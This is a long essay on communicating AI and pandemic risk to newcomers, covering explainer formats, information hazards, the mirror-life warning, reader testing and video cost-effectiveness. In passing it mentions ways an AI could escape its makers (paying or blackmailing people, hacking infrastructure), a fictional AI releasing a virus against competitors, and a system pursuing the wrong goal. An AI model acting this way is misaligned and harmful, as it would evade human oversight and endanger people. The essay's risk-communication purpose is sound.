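Case was right to fold a section on remembering things with flashcards, because the argument doesn't need it. But Case also folded a list of ways an AI system could escape its makers or affect the physical world, such as paying or blackmailing people, or hacking the computers that run infrastructure. Many newcomers can't see how a program could hurt anyone, and those who don't click will miss some of the most useful answers.

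Folded corrections are also easy to miss. In 2024, Case used the example that image generators couldn't reliably draw more than four objects in the right arrangement. By December 2025 they could, and Case said so at the top of the folded section about it. Case had planned to substitute a harder example, a chessboard set up for the start of a game, but AI could draw that as well. The main text still has the original claim, dated May 2024, so readers who don't open the section will see the date but not the correction.

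Informed readers on LessWrong liked the series. One of them read the first part closely and found errors in its history and terminology. For instance, Case dated the change from rule-based AI to learned "intuition" to 2000, but the reader would have chosen 2012, when a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. The same reader still called the piece "really quite good", and another said, "I would recommend it to a friend!" This suggests that informed sharers will forgive small mistakes in a piece they otherwise like.

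These comments are the main evidence that the series works, and they come from people who already knew the subject. They don't show what a newcomer learned or how many people opened the folded sections. The reviewer also doubted that the built-in flashcards would get much use, since people read such a piece to decide whether to worry, not to memorise terms. Daniel's father might enjoy the jokes and cartoon robots, but they would put off some readers, and a legislator's adviser would hesitate to forward the series to the legislator.

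The main drawback was that the series took 19 months to appear in full. Few writers can both draw comics and program their own tools.

### One argument as a book, a website and a video

The argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* exists in several forms. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote the book for general readers and added an online supplement that covers further questions. In March 2026, 80,000 Hours released a video about the book on its AI in Context channel.

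The supplement keeps the book shorter while still giving more detail to readers who want it. On one page, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, Soares and Yudkowsky reply to people who think an AI might spare some of humanity. They explain that they don't mean their title as a statement of complete certainty. They compare it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a doctor might conceivably save the friend. The explanation is fair, but many people will hear the title and never see the page, so a qualification this important should be where people don't have to look for it.

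Making a piece in a new form can take a lot of work, as the video did. According to 80,000 Hours, the presenter Aric Floyd interviewed Soares for five hours, and the team also interviewed a sitting congressman, a former AI adviser to Donald Trump and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Phoebe Brooks had joined full time as director and editor, and the team had contracted another editor and animator, but the video still took longer than the channel's earlier ones. 80,000 Hours did not state the budget, but a group with one part-time writer clearly could not make a video like this.

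In *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, 80,000 Hours says it hopes the video will be accessible to people who have never thought about the arguments and offer something new to people "steeped in them for a long time". One viewer on the Effective Altruism Forum praised the story and the production but suspected that the video was too technical for the general public. The viewer asked who the intended audience was and whether the team had tested the video on any of them, but nobody answered in the comments.

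Another viewer couldn't follow parts of the story, including how the fictional AI used a virus to hold back its competitors and why it acted as it did when humanity went extinct. Two comments are too few to show how a large audience reacted. But people on that forum are more likely than most to know the argument already, so if one of them couldn't follow the extinction, some newcomers probably couldn't either.

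Changing the format brings in people who would never have opened the book, but it doesn't determine how much the audience needs to know. An adaptation can easily keep the assumptions of the original. One advantage of an outside team is that it can disagree with the original. The people who made the video didn't accept everything in the book, included its critics, and said where they were less confident. Someone who finds the book too certain may therefore find the video easier to pass on.

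The evidence that these forms work is mostly about reach. The book was a bestseller, and the channel's earlier videos had drawn millions of views. The best evidence about beliefs still comes from the Harvard event, where people who had heard only a little about the argument changed their estimates much more than those who knew it well.

### Choosing for a team that can afford one piece

Audiences that differ mainly in how much time they have can usually share a piece that opens with a short summary, because busy readers can stop there. Folding helps when readers have different side questions. A separate piece is worth making when two audiences need to start from different places, as Ines and the machine-learning professor do, or when one audience won't use the format.

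It therefore makes sense to write for the audience that matters most to the piece's purpose, and to add a summary and a few collapsible sections for everyone else. A second piece is worth making only if another important audience still can't use the first, nobody else has already made a suitable one, and someone has time to keep both up to date.

Suppose two volunteers have 60 hours to write an introduction to AI risk, and about an hour a month to maintain it afterwards. They want to give people like Daniel something to send to their families. Daniel will check it, but his father has to understand it, so they write for the father and ask a couple of experts to look for mistakes. Since he will give it ten minutes, they plan a page like this:

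| Part of the page | Words | Folded? |
|---|---|---|
| Summary: the conclusion, the main reason and the main doubt | 100 | No |
| How companies train AI systems | 300 | No |
| How a system could learn aims that nobody intended | 300 | No |
| Why people might not notice or be able to stop it, and how it could act outside a computer | 500 | No |
| What experts disagree about, and what governments can do | 300 | No |
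| "An AI wouldn't need to be conscious to be dangerous" | 150 | Yes |
| "Why the risk doesn't depend on an exact date" | 150 | Yes |
| "How fast AI has improved, with the latest figures" | 150 | Yes |

The visible text is 1,500 words and takes about seven minutes to read. Someone who opens every folded section will still finish in under ten minutes. The visible text includes every step the conclusion depends on, and the titles of the folded sections make sense to people who never open them.

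Tomas can read the summary and decide whether to go on. Ruth has a free afternoon and would like more detail than the page gives, but the volunteers don't need to write a longer version for her. They can link to AISafety.info's 14 articles, once they have read them and are happy to vouch for them. The professor will find the page too basic and want technical evidence. The volunteers accept this, because few of the relatives they have in mind are professors of machine learning.

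They also put nearly all the figures that will go out of date in the last folded section, so in most months they spend the hour of maintenance checking 150 words. If a new result changes the argument itself, they correct the visible text too, so that readers don't have to open a folded section to learn that a sentence above it is wrong.

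## What changes when the subject is pandemics

If the two volunteers wrote about engineered pandemics instead of AI, they could get to the danger with much less background. Daniel's father needs 300 words on how companies train AI systems before the rest makes sense, but he already knows what a pandemic is from living through one. He doesn't know why a future one could be far worse, or why anyone would release a disease on purpose. The volunteers would also have to choose their examples more carefully, since some details that make the danger vivid could help someone start a pandemic.

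### Starting from COVID-19

The pandemic article by 80,000 Hours mentions COVID-19 in its second sentence. Everyone remembers COVID-19, so a writer needn't explain contagion. But nearly all readers came through it well enough, and they may take it as the measure of how bad a pandemic can get. Its seven million recorded deaths equal less than 0.1% of the people alive today, and even a true toll several times higher would be well under 1%. A pandemic that killed as large a share of humanity as the Black Death did would kill more than 800 million people today.

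Past pandemics only partly explain the existential risk, because a natural disease is unlikely to kill everyone. Our species has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If natural causes had a 10% chance of wiping out humanity each century, the chance of surviving that long would be less than 1 in 10^91. At a 0.001% chance per century, it would be 98%, so the natural risk is probably very low.

The writer then has to explain why an engineered disease would be different. Luisa Rodriguez, who narrated both of the 2024 videos by 80,000 Hours, described two likely doubts when she introduced an episode of its podcast. People may find it hard to believe that anyone would want to bring down civilisation, and that such a person would have the skills.

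Past attacks only partly resolve the first doubt. In 1984 followers of the Rajneesh movement contaminated salad bars in Oregon, hoping to influence an election, and more than 750 people fell ill. In 2001 someone posted anthrax to American news outlets and senators, and five people died. These cases show that people will use disease as a weapon, but neither was anything like an attempt to end civilisation. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that few people want to use disease this way and that even those who do may not aim for the worst possible result.

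A laboratory accident makes a better first example for newcomers than a deliberate attack, even if attacks matter more. They will probably find an accident easier to believe, because no one has to intend harm. In 1978, a year after smallpox had disappeared from nature, it escaped from a British laboratory and killed someone. 80,000 Hours thinks a disastrous accident is more likely than a mass attack, but suspects that deliberate misuse is the greater danger overall, because an attacker could try to do as much damage as possible.

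COVID-19 also left some readers tired of the subject and others suspicious of health officials. A writer can reduce this problem by using COVID-19 only to show scale and taking examples of accidents from elsewhere. If the first example of a laboratory leak is the disputed origin of COVID-19, readers may argue about that for the rest of the piece. Trust in health officials varies by country and political party, so a writer should check recent local polls before relying on an official as the main authority.

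### Information hazards

An information hazard is true information whose spread could help someone cause harm. Bakerlee and Alexanian set out some rules for newcomers in *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions*, which an online course adapted in 2024. They note that even general warnings can backfire. In a 1999 email Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote that the group had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how simple they were to produce.

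In a hypothetical case from the guidance, a new weapon design accounts for 5% of the risk of a biological catastrophe over the next 30 years and will become widely known in ten years whatever anyone does. If someone publishes it now, the world will face it for 30 years instead of 20, so the risk from that design will rise by half. Bakerlee and Alexanian call this an extra 2.5 percentage points of risk, but the 5% was a share of the total, so the total would grow by only a fortieth, for example from 2% to 2.05%. If the catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity, that increase would be equivalent to about 400,000 deaths on average, which is more than a vivid example in an explainer could justify.

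Such details also help the public less than one might expect. A software company can usually patch a flaw once somebody finds it, but weaknesses in the human body are much harder to fix. Many of the best defences, including cleaner indoor air, better protective equipment and vaccines that scientists can quickly redesign, work against a wide range of diseases. Readers can support them without knowing which disease to fear most.

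The guidance suggests a few ways for someone writing an explainer to decide what to leave out. Well-known historical events are usually safe to include, but speculation about new ways to cause harm isn't. A writer who needs an extreme case can describe an imaginary virus by how many people it kills and how easily it spreads, without suggesting how it might work. Some public facts are still worth omitting, because a popular video can draw attention to something that only a few specialists had noticed. Writers also shouldn't make these decisions alone, because if 25 people discover the same dangerous fact, one of them can make it public even if the other 24 keep quiet.

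### A pandemic video and its critics

Happier World's *The Next Pandemic Could Be Worse, What Can We Do?* is a video of just under 15 minutes about engineered pandemics. Its maker directed it for a master's degree in television. The maker knew about information hazards, and so discussed the script with a couple of writers on that subject before releasing the video.

A video about pandemics gives newcomers fewer concrete examples than one about AI, which can describe a system's failures in full detail. Historical examples can partly make up for this. One viewer hadn't known that people had turned smallpox, cholera, anthrax and plague into weapons. Another liked a simple animated graph that compared an engineered pandemic with a natural one without going into any biology.

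Experts are harder to satisfy. In the video, an interviewee, Michael Montague, argues that extinction is unlikely, partly because it is hard to predict which pathogens would succeed against the immune system. One viewer thought this sounded improvised and asked how he could know that future technology wouldn't make prediction easier, or that a persistent attacker wouldn't succeed eventually. The questions are reasonable, but a full answer could involve the kind of speculation that a careful writer avoids. The maker could still have summarised the best published argument against extinction and admitted that new technology might weaken it.

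An introduction can withhold dangerous information and still give evidence for its claims. The same video mentioned al-Qaeda's pursuit of biological weapons with little detail and no clear source, and a viewer suggested publishing a list of sources alongside it. A link to a historical account would have helped sceptics without helping anyone build a weapon.

People who share a piece need to know that it is safe to spread. Daniel works in biosecurity and would be embarrassed to send round something careless. A line such as "Two biosecurity specialists checked this article for information that could help someone cause harm" would reassure him. The line shouldn't mention what they removed, because that would tell curious readers where to look. The maker of A Happier World also cut a short pitch for effective altruism from the video and left a link in the description, which makes the video easier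 to send to a relative.

Viewers also praised how much of the video was about solutions. Solutions are a good use of the space when a writer can't say much about the worst threats.

### The warning about mirror life

Scientists occasionally decide to describe a new biological danger in detail, as 38 of them did in December 2024 when they warned against creating mirror life. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms, like a left and a right glove, but all known life uses right-handed DNA and builds its proteins from left-handed parts. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, but the scientists feared that immune systems would often fail to recognise it and that the viruses and predators that control ordinary bacteria couldn't attack it. It might then spread through the environment, causing fatal infections in people, animals and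 plants.

The short version of the warning is *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), an article of about 2,000 words in *Science* for other scientists, funders, governments, industry and the public. The group argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that they would be safe, and that funders should not support attempts. Research on individual mirror molecules, which may make useful drugs, could continue. Most of the group had begun as sceptics, and some had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves. This makes their warning easier to believe, as it does for AI researchers who gave up money or jobs to speak freely.

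The evidence is in a 300-page technical report, which suits a specialist who wants to check a particular step. The report's abstract, quoted in the forum post *Technical report on mirror bacteria*, describes it as the first comprehensive assessment of the risks.

The report also explains why the scientists went public. Well-meaning researchers already had funding to work towards mirror life, so if the scientists had stayed silent, someone would probably have created it. Making a mirror bacterium within a decade would take an effort on the scale of the Human Genome Project, so the warning gave malicious people little they could use soon, and scientists still had time to keep the hardest steps out of reach. The basic idea had also been public since the 1990s. These reasons wouldn't justify publicising a weapon that a small group could build next year.

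Two of the scientists explained the warning to policy readers in Think Global Health in 2025, comparing the problem to putting a left hand into a right-handed glove. *Biological risk from the mirror world*, an essay by Jason Crawford, made the comparison with shoes instead. Kevin Esvelt, one of the scientists, had briefed Crawford, who kept his summary of their work separate from his own opinions. This makes the essay easier to share for someone who agrees only with the summary. One reader had vaguely heard of mirror life but hadn't understood why it would be dangerous until reading the essay.

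WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) gives difficult answers to plain questions such as "What is mirror life?". The answers include "kilobase-length nucleic acids", a phrase from the *Science* article, and "achiral or racemic antibiotics". Ines, a pharmacist, could probably cope with the antibiotics, but Tomas would give up. By November 2026 the subject had reached popular science news in Nield's *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (2026).

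| Publication | Main readers | The danger as described |
|---|---|---|
| Adamala and colleagues | Scientists, funders and governments | The group "cannot rule out" lethal infections in a substantial fraction of species, including humans |
| Think Global Health | People interested in health policy | Fatal infections and irreversible damage to ecosystems are plausible |
| *Biological risk from the mirror world* | General readers who like science | In a world overrun by mirror bacteria, humanity might survive with only a few other species |
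| WHO | Governments and the public | Catastrophic harm is plausible |
| Nield | The general public | The headline says scientists fear it "could end humanity" |

The headline isn't absurd, since an infection that wiped out crops and livestock might well cause human extinction. But the *Science* article never put it that way, and someone who reads only the headline will miss how uncertain the scientists were.

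Estimates of the timing vary too. Adamala and colleagues thought the ability to create mirror life was probably at least a decade away, and an article in Think Global Health gave a range of 10 to 30 years. 80,000 Hours writes that mirror bacteria might become possible in less than a decade. A writer summarising the warning should work from the original, not from another summary.

Because the scientists had published their reasoning, critics could argue with it. One reader of Crawford's essay saw a less than 1% chance that a mirror bacterium would be meaningfully more dangerous to people than its ordinary twin, since antibodies can recognise all sorts of unnatural substances. A reply quoted the *Science* article, which reports that mirror proteins did not reliably trigger antibody production in experiments. In BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026), the biochemist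 David Perrin also calls the evidence for immune evasion weak, because short chains of mirror molecules have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. The dispute isn't settled, but readers can see what it is about, whereas the viewer who questioned Montague's argument had much less to go on.

Openness has a drawback, though. Another reader of the essay responded by imagining ways mirror bacteria could become even worse, which is what Bakerlee and Alexanian ask people not to do. Anyone who publishes an explainer like this should be ready to moderate the comments.

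### After the warning

The warning had its clearest effect on scientists. In February 2025, after a meeting at Asilomar in California, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers joined the original group in signing a statement against creating mirror life unless future research convincingly showed that it wouldn't pose severe risks. Think Global Health reported that year that all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped, as far as its authors knew. More than a hundred scientists then met in Paris and streamed a symposium to the public. David Relman, one of the 38, said the group had hoped to find a fatal flaw in its own logic but "could not find one", according to CISAC's *Health Policy Forum*.

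Governments have moved more slowly. In March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board warned that the ability to develop mirror life was growing. BBC Science Focus reported in July that a global moratorium was still only a proposal. Scientists also disagreed about where research should stop, especially over whether anyone should build a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins.

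The few people who might have created mirror bacteria most needed to hear the warning, and some of them had helped to write it. Their change of course is therefore little evidence that articles for the public made a difference. Public understanding may matter more once legislators have to decide which research to restrict.

A commenter on the forum post saw another benefit, that people could finally discuss a worst-case biological risk openly in a field that had seemed "cloaked in secrecy". Someone else replied that there were already some examples of such discussion. Mirror life is still unusually useful to a writer, because experts have chosen to make so much of their reasoning public. But it isn't typical. Adamala and colleagues thought countermeasures could never protect whole ecosystems, so the main remedy is to avoid building it. For an engineered virus, better ventilation and faster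 vaccines could help a great deal. A piece whose only example is mirror life could leave readers thinking that such measures are pointless.

### The 80,000 Hours videos compared

The 80,000 Hours pandemic video came out nine months before the mirror life warning, so it couldn't include that warning. The December 2023 version of the article behind the video (80,000 Hours, 2020) opened with the deadliest pandemics in history and COVID-19. The video's title, *The next Black Death (or worse)*, draws on the same history.

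The AI video, *Could AI wipe out humanity?*, had no past catastrophe to draw on. 80,000 Hours described how the crew used macro lenses to make a tiny city of circuit boards look big. The website's articles still differ in this way. In its current AI article, 80,000 Hours asks readers to imagine living 15,000 years ago and hearing that people would one day fly, while in its pandemic article it reminds them of something they lived through.

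Readers who assume that somebody must be dealing with the problem also need a different answer for each subject. An earlier AI article, *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, could say that only about 300 people in the world were working directly on it. For pandemics, 80,000 Hours cites an estimate of about $130 billion in global spending on preventing and mitigating outbreaks, so it has to argue that very little of that money goes towards the worst ones. Because $130 billion sounds like plenty, this point is harder to make in ten minutes.

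Happier World's 2022 video *What Are The Biggest Threats To Humanity?* covers both AI and pandemics. The AI part is more than twice as long. It needs several examples, including a boat-racing game, to explain how a system could pursue the wrong goal, and has only a short passage on who is trying to prevent this. About half of the pandemic part is on solutions, such as testing wastewater for new viruses and using lamps that kill viruses in the air. Viewers already understand how a disease spreads, so the pandemic part can turn to solutions sooner.

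The pandemic part also has weaknesses. The introduction says that a laboratory leak may have caused more than 700,000 deaths, a reference to the 1977 flu pandemic, but the script later notes that a badly planned vaccine trial could have been responsible. The video also gives Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 30 chance that an engineered pandemic will cause an existential catastrophe within a century, without another estimate for comparison. That is more than three times the highest median estimate for extinction in the 2022 forecasting tournament. Ord included catastrophes short of extinction, which may explain some of the difference, but people who watch the video now won't learn from it that others put the risk much lower.

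### Where AI and biology meet

A Happier World covered pandemics and AI in separate chapters. Newer explainers often connect them, because AI systems can now help with biological research. In the January 2026 80,000 Hours podcast episode *AI designs genomes from scratch & outperforms virologists at lab work*, Richard Moulange discusses why AI's help is most dangerous when it goes to people with some skill and resources rather than amateurs. The episode's summary cites Anthropic research in which AI made biologists with doctorates meaningfully better at weapons-relevant tasks, and the effect grew with each new generation of models.

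The worry that AI could help trained biologists is different from the one that led companies to add safeguards in 2025, which was that AI might help novices. A writer should make clear which group a claim is about. "AI could help a trained biologist do dangerous work faster" is still worrying, and it is more accurate than "AI could let anyone make a plague." The claim about plagues is easy to remember, but a reader who knows how hard laboratory work is will stop trusting a piece that makes it.

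An explainer can make its point about AI and biological weapons without quoting a chatbot's answers. *How to solve AI biosecurity*, a forum post, recounts a *New York Times* investigation from April 2026 into what happened when people asked leading models for help with such weapons. The newspaper held back some of the answers because an expert thought them too dangerous to share, but it described others, and the post repeats them. An explainer can leave those out too, because readers only need to know that scientists got answers that alarmed an expert.

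A writer who covers both subjects should also separate misuse from loss of control. In one case a person uses AI to make a disease, and in the other nobody can stop the AI. Tomas may have heard of both dangers and run them together. A short passage could distinguish them:

> Some people fear that AI will escape human control. Others are more worried that a trained person could use it to create a dangerous disease. Tests of AI systems might reduce both risks. Cleaner indoor air and faster vaccines would help protect people from such a disease even if the tests failed.

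## Testing a draft and measuring whom it reached

A writer can test that passage on Tomas by letting him read it, taking it away and asking him to explain the two dangers. If he answers that an AI might escape and invent a plague, he is still treating them as one danger. This test takes almost no effort before release. Once the piece is out, it is easy to count how many people opened it but much harder to learn who they were and what they took from it.

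### Asking readers to retell the argument

The easiest useful test is to have a few people from the intended audience read the draft aloud, one at a time, while the writer listens. People stumble over badly built sentences and go back when they lose track of the argument. The writer should note these places without explaining anything, because Ines will have nobody to explain things to her on the train. Each reader then puts the draft away and explains the argument as if to a friend.

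Asking readers to retell an argument can reveal a gap in their understanding that a direct question would miss. AI Impacts asked people in its polls whether they understood the argument they had just read. That is quick, but someone can honestly answer yes and be wrong. Suppose Ines reads the volunteers' page about AI and says, "Companies train these systems, and one day they get clever enough to turn on us." She has remembered the training, but not how it could produce an aim that nobody intended. The volunteers can tell which 300 words to rewrite because she has put a film plot in place of that explanation.

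They should decide beforehand what a good retelling includes, or they will be tempted to give Ines credit for anything close. For their page, she should be able to explain how a system could learn the wrong aim, why its makers might not notice and why people might not be able to stop it. She should also know that experts disagree. They should ask her what is still uncertain, because easy texts can make readers overconfident.

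Five or six readers are often enough to find a step in the argument that hardly anyone follows, but far too few to estimate what percentage of newcomers would follow it.

### Tests for busy readers and sharers

Tomas may never reach the end of the page, so the volunteers would learn little about him from a test of the whole argument. They could give him the page on his phone, let him skim it as he normally would, and stop him after two minutes. After talking about something else for a few minutes, they could ask what he remembers. He should remember the conclusion, the main reason for it and the main doubt. If he remembers only a striking story about an AI system that hacked other computers, and can't say why it matters, the story is in the wrong place.

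It is better to watch what informed sharers do than to ask their opinion, as with ControlAI's lawmakers. A writer could ask 20 people like Daniel to read a primer and send it to one person if they are happy with it. Each of the 20 gets a separate link, so the writer can count visits. If 12 people send it and only three recipients open it, the problem is probably the title or the message preview, because the other nine recipients never saw the text. If only three people send it, the writer should ask the other 17 what put them off. Some messaging apps automatically fetch a page to build a preview, which can look like a visit, so the writer should also ask the senders whether anyone replied.

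Test results can surprise even professional testers. Engagious learned that its script needed an example of real harm only because the first version fell short. The firm ran its July and August dial tests with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Conservatives were more willing to accept particular safety measures than "more regulation" in general, while some liberals doubted that anyone would enforce the rules competently. A writer working alone would have had trouble guessing either reaction.

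Engagious also played participants an opposing script about what AI would do for health, food and the economy, and they disbelieved many of its promises. Testing an opposing script is a sensible way to check whether participants like everything they hear. If they do, their reactions aren't much help in choosing between drafts.

### How many people a comparison needs

If two drafts remain after these conversations, the writer can compare them by giving each participant one at random and asking everyone the same questions. Whoever scores the answers shouldn't know which draft each participant read. Both groups should also answer in the same format, unlike in AI Impacts' polls, some of which used text boxes and others sliders or buttons.

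*The As-If Machine* has a good design to copy. It tested whether a personalised story would increase support for science funding. The study recruited American adults, with quotas for age, sex and political party, and divided them into three groups. One group spent about six minutes using an AI tool to co-write an account of what would happen to them if funding cuts delayed a specialist appointment by 14 months. Another read a story about a girl cured of cancer by a new therapy. The third co-wrote something unrelated to policy.

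The cancer story was also clearly pro-science, so comparing it with the personalised account helped to separate the account's effect from the effect of people guessing what the researchers hoped to hear. The unrelated writing showed the effect of the activity alone. The researchers registered their predictions in advance, including one that the account's effect would be larger among people who knew little about the subject. Someone testing an explainer could use two drafts and an unrelated article of the same length, and ask everyone beforehand how much they had heard about AI risk.

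The difficulty is the number of people. Suppose half of the newcomers who read the old draft can explain how an AI system might learn an aim nobody intended, and the writer hopes a new draft will raise this to 60%. The number of people needed for each draft is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. The 7.85 comes from two conventional choices, a 5% chance of finding a difference when there isn't one and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the expected size. With shares of 0.5 and 0.6, n is 7.85 × 0.49 ÷ 0.01, or about 385. The two drafts together need 770 people, and the unrelated article would need another 385.

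Detecting an improvement of 20 points would take only about 90 people per draft, but detecting one of five points would take about 1,560. With 20 people per draft, the writer could reliably detect only differences of nearly 40 points or more. Showing that a draft helps newcomers more than other readers would take an even larger sample. A small team should therefore use its few readers to find faults and, if two drafts seem equally good, pick the shorter one.

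A film's budget can more easily cover a comparison. Paying 770 participants $3 each would cost $2,310, while each of 80,000 Hours' first two AI in Context films cost more than $150,000. Messinger writes that the team was still working on both scripts at the last minute, which led to reshoots and extra voiceovers. Colleagues, outside volunteers and technical advisers commented on the scripts, but she mentions no test in which newcomers had to explain the argument.

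People may react differently to a script on paper than to the finished video, because the script lacks the pictures and the presenter. One experiment suggests that the difference can be smaller than film-makers expect. *Let's Get Reel* (2026) compared an AI-generated video about international relations with a long text, the same kind of text with AI-generated images, and a short text. The researchers had predicted that the video would produce the strongest emotional response, but it didn't. The experiment measured emotion rather than understanding, and a good human presenter might do better than an AI-generated video. But good production is unlikely to make a script clear if it confuses people on paper.

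### What 80,000 Hours knows about its viewers

80,000 Hours has published unusually detailed figures for those two films. Messinger gave these in December 2025:

| | *AI 2027* film | "MechaHitler" film |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Cost, including staff time | About $160,000 | About $174,000 |
| Cost per hour watched | $0.11 | $0.39 |
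| Average percentage viewed | 29% | 35% |

The team had expected the first film to get between 15,000 and 50,000 views. By March 2026 the two films had passed ten million and three million views, according to Messinger and Floyd's *New Video* (2026). The cost figures are less exact than the view counts. Messinger assumed that the second film took about as much staff time as the first, 450 hours, and dividing its cost by its hours gives $0.42 rather than $0.39.

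Dividing hours by views gives a little over nine minutes per view for both films, so the second film's higher average percentage viewed may reflect the films' lengths more than how well they held people's attention. A writer comparing pieces of different lengths should look at the minutes as well.

The first film cost 11 cents per hour of viewing, which is very cheap, but the hour may not be worth much. Messinger values an hour of viewing at between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading the 80,000 Hours website. Viewers are less likely to be the people the organisation wants, and they may be half-watching, but more of them would never have found the website. At a third, the first film cost 33 cents for the equivalent of one reading hour. At a three-hundredth, it cost $33 and the second film cost $117.

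Messinger thinks that even the lowest value compares well with other programmes 80,000 Hours considers worthwhile. As a rough comparison, 80,000 Hours (2025) put its 2024 costs at $10.38 million and its audience's time at 578,733 hours, or about $18 an hour. The costs include career advice and a job board but the hours don't, so its articles and podcasts must cost less than $18 an hour. If the three-hundredth is right, the films were not especially good value compared with articles, but if the third is right, hardly anything else 80,000 Hours does is nearly as cost-effective.

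The range is so wide because, as Messinger admits, the team doesn't have good data on who is watching or whether the films change what people do. A commenter who worked on evaluating animal charities asked what the team was trying to achieve and how it would know if it had succeeded. Messinger replied in January 2026 that the team had no end metric yet and that this was its biggest open question.

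The same organisation measures other work much more closely. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* (2026) reports that a survey of 91 employers about its job board found about 181 new placements. The 45 employers who gave usable answers traced about a fifth of their top candidates to the board. They also said the board was sending them more weak candidates than before, a change that would have looked like growth in a count of clicks. For the "MechaHitler" film, the update gives the number of views and Hank Green's recommendation.

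Millions of anonymous viewers are harder to ask than employers, but a few hundred answers to a short survey would show roughly how many had heard the argument before. The team would need to allow for keen viewers being the most likely to reply.

### From 58.7% to 23.3%

Even a simple viewing figure can be hard to interpret. In 2024, soon after releasing its ten-minute AI video, 80,000 Hours reported that viewers had watched 58.7% of it on average and that a quarter had watched it all. The December 2025 retrospective gives an average of 34.8% for the pandemic video and 23.3% for the same AI video. Messinger doesn't mention the earlier AI video figure, and the gap remains unexplained.

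Paid promotion may explain why viewers left early. 80,000 Hours had advertised the video widely, and at about 1.1 million views it had only about 500 likes, or one for every 2,200 views. The *AI 2027* film had one for every 24. People who see a video through paid promotion are more likely to leave early.

But advertising alone doesn't explain the fall, because 80,000 Hours believed that the 58.7% already included viewers from YouTube advertisements. Advertisements on other platforms, which did much worse, were separate. Later viewers may have been less interested, but there would have to be very many. If the first 1.1 million views averaged 58.7% and every later viewer left immediately, it would take about 2.8 million total views for the average to fall to 23.3%, and more if later viewers watched any of the video. The two figures may also count different kinds of views.

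80,000 Hours defended the advertising by saying that it brought the videos many more viewers. It also pointed out that growth without advertising is unpredictable and favours popular topics. These are reasonable arguments for advertising, but advertising makes it more important to report paid and unpaid viewing separately.

The organisation's wider experience with advertising was mixed. Over two and a half years it spent $4.8 million on social media advertisements and sponsorships of YouTube creators. The results generally met or exceeded its expectations, and its newsletter grew from 279,037 subscribers at the end of 2022 to 562,535 at the end of 2024. In 2025, however, an internal analysis suggested that the advertisements weren't attracting especially promising users as cheaply as the organisation wanted, and it cut its marketing budget from about $3 million a year to about $1 million.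 Subscriber growth had been a poor guide to whether the advertising served the organisation's aim of getting people to change careers.

### The quality-adjusted viewer minute

Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, proposed a measure that takes the audience into account. They multiply six numbers:

quality-adjusted viewer minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

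The first three give the minutes people spent watching. Abramovitch and Chen used creators' data where they could get it, and otherwise usually assumed that people watched a third of each video. The other three are judgements.

Qa is the quality of the audience. A random sample of humanity scores 1. People with more influence, or at a turning point in their careers, score higher, and an audience of only the American president might score a billion. Abramovitch and Chen expect most values to be between 1 and 10.

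Qf is the fidelity of the message, which covers how important it is and how well the video conveys it. An average video by Robert Miles, one of the first people to explain AI safety on YouTube, scores 1. If someone would trade two minutes of another video for one minute of Miles's, the other video scores 0.5.

Qm, the alignment of the message, measures how far the evaluator agrees with the video's message, on a scale from −1 to 1. An evaluator who most wants viewers to take up careers in AI safety might give 0.5 to a video calling for a pause in AI development, and would give −1 to a video with the exact opposite of their preferred message. Two people who agree on every fact about a video could therefore give it opposite scores.

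Dividing the result by the cost in dollars measures cost-effectiveness. Abramovitch and Chen count unpaid work as a cost and subtract any revenue. They estimated that good AI safety channels produced 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. For comparison, paying people to watch at about $6 an hour, the average income worldwide, would buy ten unadjusted minutes per dollar.

The *AI 2027* film is 34 minutes long and cost $160,000. Its 8.9 million views, at an average of 29% watched, come to about 88 million minutes, or 548 minutes per dollar. Abramovitch gave the channel 0.5 for fidelity, so an evaluator who agrees completely with its message has only the audience weight left to choose. By the original estimates, Miles's channel had 31.6 million minutes of viewing and had cost $1 million. It scores 379 per dollar with a fidelity of 1, Abramovitch's audience weight of 12 and full agreement with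 its message.

| Audience weight for the film | Adjusted minutes per dollar | Compared with Miles's 379 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, a random sample of humanity | 274 | Lower |
| 2, the lowest weight Abramovitch gave any channel | 548 | Higher |
| 4, his weight for the animated channel Rational Animations | 1,097 | Nearly three times as high |
| 12, the same as Miles | 3,291 | Nearly nine times as high |

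The film can therefore rank below Miles's channel or far above it depending on the weights, even if the facts about who watched stay the same. Raising Miles's weight would reverse the order again, and Abramovitch thought there was a good case for making it far higher. He had asked about 50 people to name AI safety creators, and all of them mentioned Miles first. Three said they worked in the field because of his videos. These answers are better evidence than a guess, but people who already know the field are an odd group to ask about other creators' viewers.

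### Trazzi's objections

Michaël Trazzi, who makes YouTube and TikTok videos about AI safety, disputed the data first and then the weights. Abramovitch and Chen had scored his short videos at 18 adjusted minutes per dollar. Trazzi replied that they had underestimated his viewing time by a factor of about ten and had counted $24,000 of costs when he had done only four weeks of funded work, worth $8,000. His corrections raised the score to 389.

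He also found that they had credited one podcast with its whole channel's 17 million views, when the podcast itself had about a million. He thought a third was far too high an estimate of how much of a podcast people watch, since his own most popular ones averaged 12%. He warned that some creators had bought views, which shows in an unusually low number of likes.

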